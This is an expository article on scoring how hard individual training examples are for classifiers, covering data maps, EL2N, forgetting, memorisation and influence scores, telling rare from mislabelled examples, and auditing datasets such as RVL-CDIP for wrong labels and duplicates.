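Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs trains for five epochs on photographs of a spaniel, a whippet and a puli, a breed whose corded coat resembles a mop. All three are labeled "dog".

| Photograph | Probability of "dog" after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | Forgetting events |
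|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.844 | 0.135 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Whippet | 0.2, 0.7, 0.3, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.232 | 2 of 5 | 2 |
| Puli | 0.05, 0.04, 0.1, 0.08, 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0 of 5 | 0, counted as infinite |

The whippet has two forgetting events because its probability drops below one half after the second epoch and again after the fourth.

A data map plots every example with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical. The spaniel is near the top left, in what Swayamdipta and colleagues call the easy-to-learn region, which holds most of the data. The puli is at the bottom left, among the hard-to-learn examples, and the whippet is on the right, among the "ambiguous" ones. "Ambiguous" means only that the network's probabilities fluctuate, so people might still find the whippet clear.

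Variability alone can't serve as a difficulty score, because it ranks the puli alongside the easiest examples. One reason is that variability can't exceed √(confidence × (1 − confidence)), so an example whose mean probability is close to 0 or 1 can't vary much. The same limit helps explain why data maps are bell-shaped.

### Errors, gradients and layers

A ranking may not require a full training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, measured the network's error after only a few epochs:

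EL2N(x) = the average over runs of ‖p(x) − y‖

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities, and y is a list with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the length ‖p(x) − y‖ is √2 × (1 − the probability of the recorded label). After the second epoch, it is 0.28 for the spaniel, 0.42 for the whippet and 1.36 for the puli. One epoch later, it is 0.14, 0.99 and 1.27. The whippet was nearly as easy as the spaniel and is now nearly as hard as the puli, so a score from one network at one epoch can be unreliable. Paul and colleagues averaged scores over ten training runs and found that scores from a single network worked less well.

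EL2N is a quick approximation of GraNd, the expected length of an example's gradient. The gradient describes how the example would change the network's weights in one training step. If it is short, removing the example from that step can change the loss on any other example only slightly. A long gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect, because long gradients from different examples can cancel out. Carlini and colleagues tried gradient size as a score in 2019 but rejected it because it varied too much from one trained network to another. Averaging over several networks seems to solve much of that problem.

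The original 2021 paper also reported, mistakenly, that GraNd worked on untrained networks. Kirsch tried to reproduce the work in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) and traced this result to a bug in Flax, a software library for neural networks. Most of the other findings held up, and Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper. Both GraNd and EL2N need a network that has trained for at least a few epochs.

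Variance of gradients, from *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients* (2020), measures how much each pixel's effect on the logit for the photograph's class varies during training. The score is the variance of that effect across several points in training, averaged over the pixels. It is then standardised within the class, by subtracting the class mean and dividing by the class standard deviation, so a dog is compared with other dogs. This avoids the problem of cats and dogs filling the bottom of the list. In the published version, Agarwal (2022) reports that photographs with low scores had less clutter and showed the object from more common angles.

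Prediction depth, defined in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), needs only one trained network and no record of its training. At each layer, one finds the 30 training examples whose outputs are most similar to a given photograph's and records their majority label. The depth is the first layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. If the labels at layers 1 to 6 are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, and the final answer is "cat", the depth is 4. Typical photographs should have low depths. The method requires storing every layer's output for the whole training set.

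In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) recorded the training step after which the network never misclassified a given example again. They wanted a substitute for the memorisation score that needed less computation, since estimating the score took them 250 networks, but the two measures were only moderately correlated.

Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026) adapted the approach to boosted trees in *Trajectory-Based Difficulty Scoring for Reliable Learning on Tabular Data*. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees and remain a strong choice for tabular data. The researchers followed the running total from tree to tree and measured how much it swung, how often it changed sign and whether it settled. They then trained a second model to predict the size of the error from these measurements, which lets it score new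 rows that have no label. Lavi and colleagues say the method works poorly on randomly mislabelled rows, since correctly labelled neighbours can steer the boosted trees towards the right answer.

### How reliable is one photograph's rank?

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues regarded their scores as properties of the data, and Paul and colleagues later drew a similar conclusion about EL2N. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024), Kwok, Anand and colleagues tested such claims on individual images. They trained a ResNet-20 network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and computed several difficulty scores in each run, including loss, forgetting, EL2N and variance of gradients. They also used the ensemble agreement and holdout retraining scores that Carlini's team had published.

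The scores mostly measured the same thing. All the rank correlations between average scores were above 0.6. In a principal component analysis, which identifies the combinations of scores that account for the most variation, a single component explained about 85% of the variation. This component gave nearly equal weight to every score, so it is reasonable to call it "difficulty". A score that takes little compute can therefore often replace one that takes much more.

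Individual ranks were noisy. Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over five runs, did the same with five other runs, and compared the two rankings. Depending on the score, the median photograph moved by 3–10% of the dataset, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. The 95% interval reached 10–40% of the dataset. When they split the data into an easy half and a hard half, 5–20% of the photographs switched halves. Hard examples, which are often the ones people want to find, usually varied most between runs.

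These results may be consistent with the stability that Toneva and colleagues reported for forgetting. Their counts correlated at 0.892 between single runs and at 0.976 between totals from two sets of five. Even when two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.976, the median example moves by almost 4% of the dataset, which is within the range that Kwok's team found. Forgetting counts are not normally distributed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the two studies observed similar amounts of noise and described them differently.

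Averaging over more runs reduces noise but does not remove differences between architectures. Kwok and colleagues also trained several versions of ResNet and of VGG, an older design, and found that the average difficulty of many photographs differed between them. With most of the scoring methods they tried, the scores of eight photographs perfectly distinguished VGG-16 from ResNet-20 in new training runs. The scores of the eight photographs least sensitive to architecture did no better than chance.

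I think the 2019 claim survives only as a statement about the order as a whole.

A ranking from one architecture is a fair guide to which photographs will be hard for another, but it can be badly wrong about a particular photograph. Paul's team supported their claim by showing that scores from one network could select training data for another. This works even if thousands of photographs change places in the ranking, as long as most of the selected half stays the same. Swayamdipta and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that an example's region on the map could change with the architecture. However, a statistical test over 20 or more runs can detect quite small differences, so the number of significant results does not show that most of the differences are large.

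An example's difficulty also depends on the rest of the training set. Kozal and colleagues found that photographs from the same ten CIFAR-100 classes had higher memorisation scores when the network was trained on all 100 classes than when it was trained on only those ten.

### How many runs to use and what to report

A small pilot can show how many runs a score needs. If single runs correlate at r, the averages of two separate sets of n runs should correlate at about

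n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test should be. For forgetting, with r = 0.892 and n = 5, it gives 0.976, which matches the figure Toneva and colleagues measured. Dataset Cartography's confidence and variability each correlated at 0.75 or higher between runs on one language dataset. At a correlation of 0.75, it would take about 14 runs to reach 0.976.

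Five runs are probably enough to browse the two ends of a list or compare large groups. For claims about individual photographs, ten is a sensible minimum and 20 is better. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so going from five runs to 20 halves it. Adding more scores is a poor substitute for adding runs. When Kwok and colleagues combined all their scores by taking the main component, its ranks varied about as much as those of a typical single score. Related scores from the same run, such as loss and accuracy, also tend to have similar errors, so their agreement only weakly confirms a result.

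Anyone who publishes a ranking should name the score, the architecture, the number of runs and the epochs at which they measured it. They should also give the correlation between scores from two halves of the runs and the spread of each listed example's score. For a list of the 100 hardest dogs, the most useful figure may be how many dogs appear on both halves' lists. If the ranking is meant to describe the data, at least one other architecture should produce a similar list. Runs meant to describe a particular classifier should use its architecture and training settings.

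### Training on only one end of the list

If typical examples are largely redundant, a network might learn more from atypical ones. Carlini and colleagues tested this by sorting each training set by adversarial distance and training networks on slices of 5,000 examples. On MNIST, training on the least typical slice gave the highest accuracy, nearly 99%. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, slices nearer the middle worked best. The best CIFAR-10 slice started at the 60th percentile, counting from the least typical, and training on it gave 77% accuracy.

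They then compared training on the most typical examples with training on the least typical ones, using training sets of different sizes. On MNIST, atypical examples were better at every size. Typical examples were better for training sets of up to about 10,000 examples on Fashion-MNIST and 20,000 on CIFAR-10, and atypical ones were better for larger sets.

The researchers' explanation is that almost all of MNIST is easy, so a network can learn what it needs even from the strangest digits, whereas 5,000 strange photographs are too few for it to learn what an ordinary dog looks like. Errors also matter, since about 10% of the 5,000 least typical examples were ones that a network could probably only memorise, including some with misleading or wrong labels. Adding wrong labels to 10% of any slice lowered accuracy by about 10%.

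Later experiments fit this pattern. Toneva and colleagues could remove the least-forgotten 80% of MNIST and still maintain accuracy, but only the least-forgotten 30% of CIFAR-10. Using EL2N, Paul and colleagues could remove the easiest half of CIFAR-10. That left 25,000 photographs, somewhat more than the number at which atypical examples became the better choice in the earlier 2019 experiments. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, they could remove only a quarter. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed much more, perhaps because whole groups of ordinary photographs were missing. Removing a few of the hardest examples improved accuracy, especially when some labels were wrong.

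Swayamdipta and colleagues ran a similar test on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that require common sense. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on different thirds of the data, then tested it on WinoGrande and on WSC, a separate set of similar questions.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande (%) | Accuracy on WSC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
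| Highest-confidence third | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Lowest-confidence third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Highest-variability third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the hard examples worked well here, probably in part because WinoGrande's makers had checked its labels carefully. It may also have helped that a filter had removed the test questions that simple models could answer. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs without that filter, a model trained on a random third of the examples scored within one percentage point of one trained on all of them, so choosing the examples better could improve the score only slightly.

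Even on WinoGrande, the advantage disappeared when the training set was too small. With only the most variable 17% of the examples, RoBERTa did no better than chance, although it could still learn from a random 17%. Replacing a tenth of those variable examples with easy ones let it learn again, and it then did better on WinoGrande than with the random set.

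## Telling rare examples from ambiguous and mislabelled ones

The puli in the example above and a tabby labelled "dog" would both rank as difficult, because the classifier assigns a low probability to each one's recorded label. A difficulty score therefore doesn't distinguish the rare example from the mislabelled one.

Treating all hard examples the same way does harm. Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Metadata Archaeology* that deleting hard examples to remove wrong labels often throws away useful rare ones. Training methods that give hard examples extra weight also give it to mislabelled ones, and do badly even when only a few labels are wrong.

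### Looking where the scores disagree

Carlini and colleagues looked for examples on which their five scores disagree. They first combined four of the scores into two. The boundary score covers adversarial distance and holdout retraining, and the ensemble score covers agreement and confidence. (Their text names adversarial distance and holdout retraining for both, evidently by mistake.) The privacy score remained separate. They then defined three groups, where "top" means best represented:

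| Group | Ensemble score | Boundary score | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised exceptions | Top 25% | Bottom 50% | Bottom 50% |
| Uncommon submodes | Top 50% | Top 50% | Bottom 25% |
| Canonical prototypes | Among the top | Among the top | Among the top |

An example has to meet every condition in its row. For submodes, Carlini and colleagues also refer to the union of the other two scores, so ranking in the top half on either one may be enough.

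A network can be very confident about an example close to the decision boundary if it has bent the boundary around that one example. Private training prevents this, so a privately trained network tends to misclassify the example. Among the "shirts" in Fashion-MNIST, the first recipe found one that looks like a dress, some that look like shorts, and several that look like T-shirts or pullovers, which are separate classes.

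An uncommon submode is a small group of examples that share a pattern. Ordinary networks learn this pattern well, but the noise in private training hides it. In MNIST, the second recipe found every 1 with serifs in the training set. These digits are worth keeping, and they show where more data would help.

Carlini and colleagues expect the memorised exceptions to include both wrong labels and inherently ambiguous images, and a shirt that looks like a T-shirt could be either. The recipe also uses percentiles, so it can list exceptions even when every label is right. If the three scores were unrelated, 6.25% of examples would count as memorised exceptions by chance. A submode needs several similar members, so a single puli would probably be classed as an exception, along with the tabby.

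### Why a single example is so hard to judge

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation known as the long-tail theory, which treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as spaniels on grass or pulis indoors. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. A network may be unable to label a subpopulation reliably until it has trained on at least one example from it, and many subpopulations appear in the training set exactly once.

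Whether memorising such a single example helps depends on how common its subpopulation is. Suppose a training set has 50,000 photographs, and there are 1,000 kinds of photograph that each make up 1 in 50,000 of all photographs and 37,000 kinds that are each a hundred times rarer. Each kind in the first group has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in the training set, and each kind in the second has a 1% chance, so the set should contain about 368 single examples from the first group and 366 from the second.

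Memorising the first 368 could help with 0.74% of future photographs, and memorising the other 366 with less than 0.01%. But the data do not show which examples belong to which group, so the only sure way to memorise all of the first 368 is to memorise all 734.

Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error of any learning method:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

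τ = (average of α² × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹) / (average of α × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹)

Here n is the size of the training set, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages are over all subpopulations. τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once, which is about 0.51/n in the example. Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. In that case τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a method that fits none of these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

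The theory also covers wrong labels. A tabby labelled "dog" resembles thousands of tabbies labelled "cat", so a network can infer the right label, and memorising the wrong one may do harm. If the only puli (a breed of dog) in the collection is labelled "cat", no other example shows that the label is wrong. The best policy is to memorise the recorded label as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorisation, likewise describes mislabelled examples and useful members of rare subpopulations as statistically indistinguishable during training.

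This limit applies to a learner that has only the dataset. A person who has seen puli dogs elsewhere can look briefly at an image and settle a case that couldn't be settled by any computation on the same data.

Feldman cites indirect evidence for the theory. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, networks reached 92.8% accuracy with ordinary training but 82.7% with private training, which limits memorisation. Private training also adds noise, which could account for part of the drop, so a more direct test has to measure memorisation itself.

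### The memorisation score

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, carried out such a test. They used this definition for a training example i:

mem(i) = P(i gets its recorded label, after training with i) − P(i gets its recorded label, after training without i)

Training is partly random, so the probabilities are shares of networks. If 95% of networks trained with the puli label it "dog", but only 10% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. A spaniel that nearly every network labels correctly, whether or not they trained on it, scores about 0. An example that networks get wrong even after training on it also scores about 0, so a low score does not guarantee that an example is easy.

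Influence is the same difference, measured on a test example j:

infl(i, j) = P(j gets its recorded label, after training with i) − P(j gets its recorded label, after training without i)

The obvious way to estimate these values is to leave out each example in turn and train many networks without it. With 50,000 examples, getting the standard deviation below 0.1 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang found a way to use every network for every example:

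1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each with 70% of the examples.
2. Train one network on each subset.
3. For each training example, find the share of networks that give it its recorded label, first among those whose subset included it and then among the rest. The difference is its memorisation score.
4. For each pair of a training example and a test example, compare the same two groups of networks on the test example. The difference is the influence.

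They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. Of 4,000 networks, about 2,800 would have trained on the puli and 1,200 would not. If 2,660 of the first group and 120 of the second label it "dog", the score is again 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.01. Kozal and colleagues used 250 networks, each trained on half the data. With the same labelling rates, their standard error would be about 0.03.

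On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang say the difference probably arises because most randomly chosen examples are easy and contribute little. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) reports a similar pattern for text.

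The examples with scores near 1 included atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled photographs, so the 3.4 points are the net effect of removing all three kinds. That effect is a good reason not to clean a dataset by deleting every high-scoring example, but it doesn't show that any particular example is worth keeping.

Individual pairs of training and test examples give better evidence. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example. They found 35 in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test photographs, and for 1,298 of these only one training example had that much influence.

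On CIFAR-100, they also removed all the training examples in the pairs. Accuracy on the paired test photographs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. That drop accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost in overall accuracy, so the removed examples had helped with almost nothing else, as the long-tail theory predicts.

A pair is therefore strong evidence that a memorised example is useful, unless the two pictures are nearly the same. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. Roughly 410,000 of ImageNet's about 1.28 million training photographs scored at least 0.3 for memorisation, and at most 1,641 of those belong to a pair. The absence of a pair proves little, because the unpaired photographs include rare ones that happen to have no counterpart in the test set, as well as errors. Counting pairs within a class may also miss some benefits, since *Memorizing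 Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### A failed shortcut and a failed search

Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computing, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the whole training set, kept its features, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found 38 examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 from full retraining. The network that supplied the features had trained on every example and had already placed the memorised ones close to others of their class, so leaving an example out when retraining the last layer did not remove its effect.

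In 2019, Carlini and colleagues trained many networks on MNIST, each with one training digit left out, and saw no statistically significant change in the predictions for any test digit. Feldman and Zhang's results also explain why. MNIST's 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits form 600 million possible pairs, and Feldman and Zhang found only 35 in which the training digit had a large influence on the prediction for the test digit.

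Even for one of those 35, we learn very little from a single network trained without the digit. It classifies the test digit either correctly or incorrectly, but we want to know whether the chance of a correct answer has fallen from, say, 95% to 80%. Detecting such a drop reliably among so many pairs would take a few hundred networks for each digit left out. If the networks are trained on random subsets instead, each digit is missing from the training data of about 1,200 of the same 4,000 networks.

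### Watching what a network forgets

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, describe a test that needs only two rounds of training. They split the data at random into halves A and B, train a network on A until it classifies all of A correctly, and then continue training it on B alone. For each example in A, they record two times:

- The learning time is the epoch in the first round after which the network always classifies the example correctly.
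- The forgetting time is the epoch in the second round after which it never does.

If A contains a tabby labelled "dog", training on the many tabbies labelled "cat" in B soon makes the classifier forget the wrong label it memorised. B probably contains few pulis or none, so it has few examples that conflict with the label of a puli in A. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model, assuming that B contains no rare or mislabelled examples. In that model, predictions for mislabelled examples change first, and predictions for rare examples change only after much longer training. Predictions stay correct for examples from groups that are hard to classify but not rare.

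To test the method, they changed 10% of the labels at random and measured how well several scores separated the changed labels from the rest. The table gives each score's AUROC.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events in the first round | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Correct answers over the first round | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Confidence in the label over the first round | 0.947 | 0.860 |
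| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

Combining forgetting time with a score from the first round works best on both datasets, though forgetting time alone is not always better than a first-round score. Forgetting events do badly, probably because the network learns many wrong labels so late that it has little time left to forget them.

Removing examples separated the rare from the mislabelled more clearly. When Maini and colleagues removed the examples that the network learned last, accuracy fell more than after random removal, which suggests that many of them were rare and useful. When some labels were wrong, accuracy rose after they removed the examples that the network forgot first. When they had not changed any labels, removing the examples forgotten first did less harm than random removal. The method also found labelling errors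 that were already in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The sentences that a language model forgot by the third epoch included "Lacks depth" with a positive label.

Forgetting time can't identify rare examples by itself. In a version of CIFAR-100 with subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 examples, learning time depended strongly on subgroup size, but forgetting time hardly did. An example that the network learned late but did not forget is therefore a good candidate for being rare or complex.

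The second round also needs a suitable learning rate, because the network learns B without forgetting anything if the rate is very low and may forget everything if it is very high. B should also contain the same classes as A. When Kozal and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of new classes, the networks soon forgot examples with high memorisation scores, which include both rare and mislabelled ones.

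An example that a network forgets quickly may still be correctly labelled. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from planes, it soon forgot planes with green backgrounds and horses with blue ones. Those photographs had the right labels but were exceptions to a shortcut the network had learned. In a collection where most dogs stand on grass and most cats sit indoors, a correctly labelled dog on a sofa could behave much like a mislabelled cat.

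### Comparing examples with known cases

Siddiqui and colleagues add probes, which are examples whose type they already know, to the training data in sets of 250. One set contains typical examples and another atypical ones, chosen by how reliably networks classify an example they have not trained on. They make other sets by giving random photographs random labels or adding visual noise.

The method then records each example's loss after every epoch to get its loss curve. For an example of unknown type, it finds the 20 probes with the most similar curves and counts how many are of each type. If 12 are atypical, 7 have random labels and 1 is noisy, the example gets a 60% probability of being atypical and a 35% probability of being mislabelled, so a person should check it.

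On ImageNet, the method identified the type of about 82% of held-out probes when choosing among the four types that are easiest to separate, compared with 25% for guessing. When two more types were added, one of which was out-of-distribution images, accuracy was about 78%, compared with 17% for guessing.

These figures may overstate how well the method works on natural data, because the probes are clear cases. When Siddiqui and colleagues looked at the ImageNet photographs that the method matched to probes with random labels, they found that some were mislabelled, but others were artistic or ambiguous, had barely visible objects, or showed scenes to which several labels applied. The method had no probe set for ambiguous photographs, so it could not put them in a category of their own.

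Probes can help find exceptions to a shortcut if the user already has some examples of them. Siddiqui and colleagues used known minority examples as probes on two datasets with misleading cues, including photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Using these probes, they found other minority examples at least as well as with a method that looks for examples a network is slow to learn.

### Recent work on memorisation

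Several scores need less computing than the memorisation score, but they don't necessarily separate rare examples from mislabelled ones. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) scores each example by how sharply the loss curves around it, averaged over one training run. The photographs with the highest scores were again either rare or mislabelled. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the idea to image generators, where the curvature can also indicate when to stop training.

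Not every difficulty score can substitute for a memorisation score. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues found that memorisation scores did not correlate with GraNd, EL2N or forgetting counts. By contrast, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites a correlation of 0.85 between how often a network classifies an example correctly during training and how often networks that have not trained on the example classify it correctly. One possible reason for the difference is that EL2N is computed in the first few epochs, while networks tend to memorise later. Any substitute is worth checking against full memorisation scores on a small dataset before use.

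Li and colleagues also argue that existing frameworks confuse atypical examples with noise. They warn that privacy methods meant to stop networks from memorising noise also discard atypical examples that matter for fairness.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, identify a different confusion. They show that the EL2N score of a bird photograph can change a lot when they remove the background, so an ordinary bird in an unusual place may look harder than an unusual bird in an ordinary place. In a simplified model with two classes, they prove that this happens early in training if

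(2α − 1) × (strength of the background cue) > strength of the animal cue

where α is the share of examples in which the background matches the label. If 98% of dogs stand on grass and 98% of cats sit indoors, 2α − 1 is 0.96. The background then only has to be slightly stronger than the animal for every dog on a sofa to have a higher loss than every dog on grass, however typical the dog.

To fix this, they train two networks and add up each example's loss over the epochs of each. The first network gives extra weight to the examples that are easiest for it, so it learns mainly the background. The second network's loss also depends on the first network's prediction. If the first gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the second's loss on that example starts at only 0.01, which leaves little to learn from it. If the probability is 0.1, the loss starts at 2.3. The second network therefore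 learns mostly from photographs with misleading backgrounds.

Fazla and Hashemi gave each photograph in a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds one score for its background and another for its animal, then used the scores to choose 10% of the photographs for training. Training on that tenth raised accuracy on the worst-classified group by 11.33 percentage points over standard training. They designed the scores for choosing training data, not for finding errors, but the scores could also help an auditor recognize a typical dog in an unusual place.

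### When a person has to look

At ten seconds per photograph, one person could look through the hardest 5,000 examples of a dataset in about 14 hours. The hardest tenth of ImageNet would take about 356 hours, so the scores have to decide what the person sees first. A reasonable procedure is:

1. **Sort each class separately and look at the hardest hundred together.** If many share a background or some other irrelevant feature, the network may be using a shortcut. Keep the correctly labelled ones and test the network for that shortcut. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, a study of tumour detection, consider a misleading feature shared by many examples more harmful than memorisation of individual ones.
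2. **Check how networks that never trained on the example classify it, and what labels similar examples have.** If the networks confidently choose another class and many similar examples have that label, the recorded label is probably wrong. A person should confirm this before changing it, because a shortcut can produce the same result.
3. **If few or no similar examples exist, ask someone who knows the subject.** More computing on the same data is unlikely to settle the matter. Anyone can spot a tabby labelled "dog", but it may take a dog breeder to recognize a puli.
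4. **If the networks are unsure or the first reviewer hesitates, ask several people.** If they disagree, record the split instead of forcing a single label.
5. **Keep an example without review if it clearly improves predictions on a correctly labelled test example that is not a near-duplicate.** This requires influence estimates, so it is practical only when someone has already trained the networks.
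6. **If nobody has time to look, keep the example.** Removing the most memorised third of ImageNet did more harm than removing a random third, even though the memorised examples included errors.

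## Auditing a dataset for wrong labels, duplicates and giveaway cues

An audit extends these checks from single photographs to a whole dataset, to check whether it is fit to train or test a classifier. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents. It has 400,000 pages in 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and resume, all from files that American tobacco companies released because of litigation. They found that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier can reach the best published accuracy, 98.8%, only by reproducing most of those errors.

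Wrong test labels can also make a worse classifier score higher than a better one. Northcutt and colleagues found in 2021 that correcting a benchmark's test labels can change how classifiers rank on it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test photographs of cats and dogs are mislabelled. Classifier A is right about 880 of the 900 correctly labelled photographs and gives the recorded label for 60 of the mislabelled ones, so it scores 94%. Classifier B is right about 890 of the correctly labelled photographs and gives the recorded label for only 20 of the mislabelled ones, so it scores 91%. With corrected labels, A scores 92% and B scores 97%.

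A sensible order for an audit is to write criteria for each class, find duplicates, rank the suspect labels, review them by hand within a budget, estimate the error rate, and then retrain and compare. Auditors can search for giveaway cues at any point before retraining.

### Writing down what each class contains

Identifying wrong labels requires knowing what each class is supposed to contain, but RVL-CDIP had no published definitions of its categories. Larson and Leach therefore read 1,000 training pages from each category and described what was there before judging any labels. The "resume" category included business cards and executive biographies. Scanned checks made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so the labeling criteria assign them to "budget". The criteria changed several times over about two years as the reviewers found new borderline cases.

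The error rate therefore depends partly on the auditors' choices. If they had assigned checks to "invoice", different pages would count as errors. Publishing the criteria at least lets others see which decisions matter.

Some pages fit no category. The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 pages, 375 of which have the label "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 with other labels. Their predictions on the other 43 pages counted as correct.

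### Finding duplicates

A classifier can get a test page right by remembering a copy of it from the training set. The usual tool for finding copies is perceptual hashing, which gives nearly identical images nearly identical codes. It often misses two scans of the same page, because scanner noise and distortion change the code. It also misses two copies of one form filled in with different details. Larson and Leach wanted to find both kinds, so they used two stages:

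1. They computed an embedding of every page with CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. For each test page they kept the ten training pages with the most similar embeddings.
2. They compared each of these pairs in more detail. A pair counted as a duplicate if at least 100 small visual details matched and the similarity of the text was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To set these thresholds, they judged 1,472 pairs by hand. Every pair the procedure accepted was a duplicate by their definition, but it missed 17% of the duplicates. It found a match in the training set for 35.2% of the test pages, and the true share is probably higher because of the duplicates it missed. It found matches for 82% of specifications, which often follow a template, and for 2% of file folders.

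The 35.2% includes both copies and filled-in templates. Larson and Leach argue that templates should count because a document's type depends mostly on its layout. That is reasonable for a general benchmark, but a company whose classifier will process the same forms every day may want to keep such pages in its test set.

The validation set had almost the same rate, 35.4%, which suggests that duplicates are present throughout the collection. Splitting it again at random would not help. Someone has to find the duplicates first, then remove them or keep all copies on the same side of the split.

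The classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP were 1.8 to 4.2 percentage points less accurate on test pages without a detected duplicate. To check whether these pages were harder, Larson and Leach also tested zero-shot models, which choose among the category names without training on the dataset. The accuracy of six of them changed by between −0.6 and +1.4 points, so the pages do not seem to be harder in general. The accuracy of four language models that read only the text changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points, so part of the loss for text classifiers may have another cause.

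### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues also published confident learning in 2021, and it is still one of the best-known ways to rank suspect labels. It works in these steps, as Pickler, Kamassury and Silva describe in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025):

1. Split the dataset into several parts. For each part, train a network on the others and record its class probabilities for the part it has not seen.
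2. Compute a threshold for each class, which is the average probability of that class over all examples that carry its label.
3. If an example's probability for some class exceeds that class's threshold, treat it as a confident member of the class. If this is true of several classes, use the most probable one.
4. Count the examples for each combination of recorded label and confident class.
5. Scale up the counts so that each recorded label has its actual number of examples. The counts where label and confident class differ are the estimated numbers of errors.

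Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for cat and 0.7 for dog. The dog threshold is lower because the network usually predicts dogs with less confidence. An image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.75 exceeds the dog threshold, so the method counts it as a suspected dog. An image labelled "cat" with a dog probability of 0.65 exceeds neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count, even though the network gives dog a higher probability than cat.

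Suppose 1,000 images have the label "cat", and 700 of them are confident cats, 50 are confident dogs and 250 are neither. The estimated number of dogs among the 1,000 is 50/750 × 1,000, or about 67.

There are two main rules for choosing which 67 images to flag, both described in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025). Pruning by class takes the images with the lowest cat probability, while pruning by noise rate takes those whose dog probability exceeds their cat probability by the most. With only two classes, the rules pick the same images. With more classes, the second rule favours images for which the network gives a high probability to one particular other class. A stricter option is to flag only the images that both rules pick.

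### Area under the margin

Area under the margin needs only one training run. Like the scores from training dynamics described earlier, it follows each example from epoch to epoch. The margin is the logit of the recorded label minus the highest other logit, and the score is its average over all epochs:

AUM(x) = the average over epochs of (logit of the recorded label − highest other logit)

A tabby labelled "dog" with margins of −3, −2, −1 and 2 in four epochs has a score of −1, the average of the four. By the last epoch the network has memorised the wrong label, but the average still reflects the earlier epochs, when the network ranked "cat" above "dog". A correctly labelled spaniel with margins of 1, 3, 4 and 4 has a score of 3.

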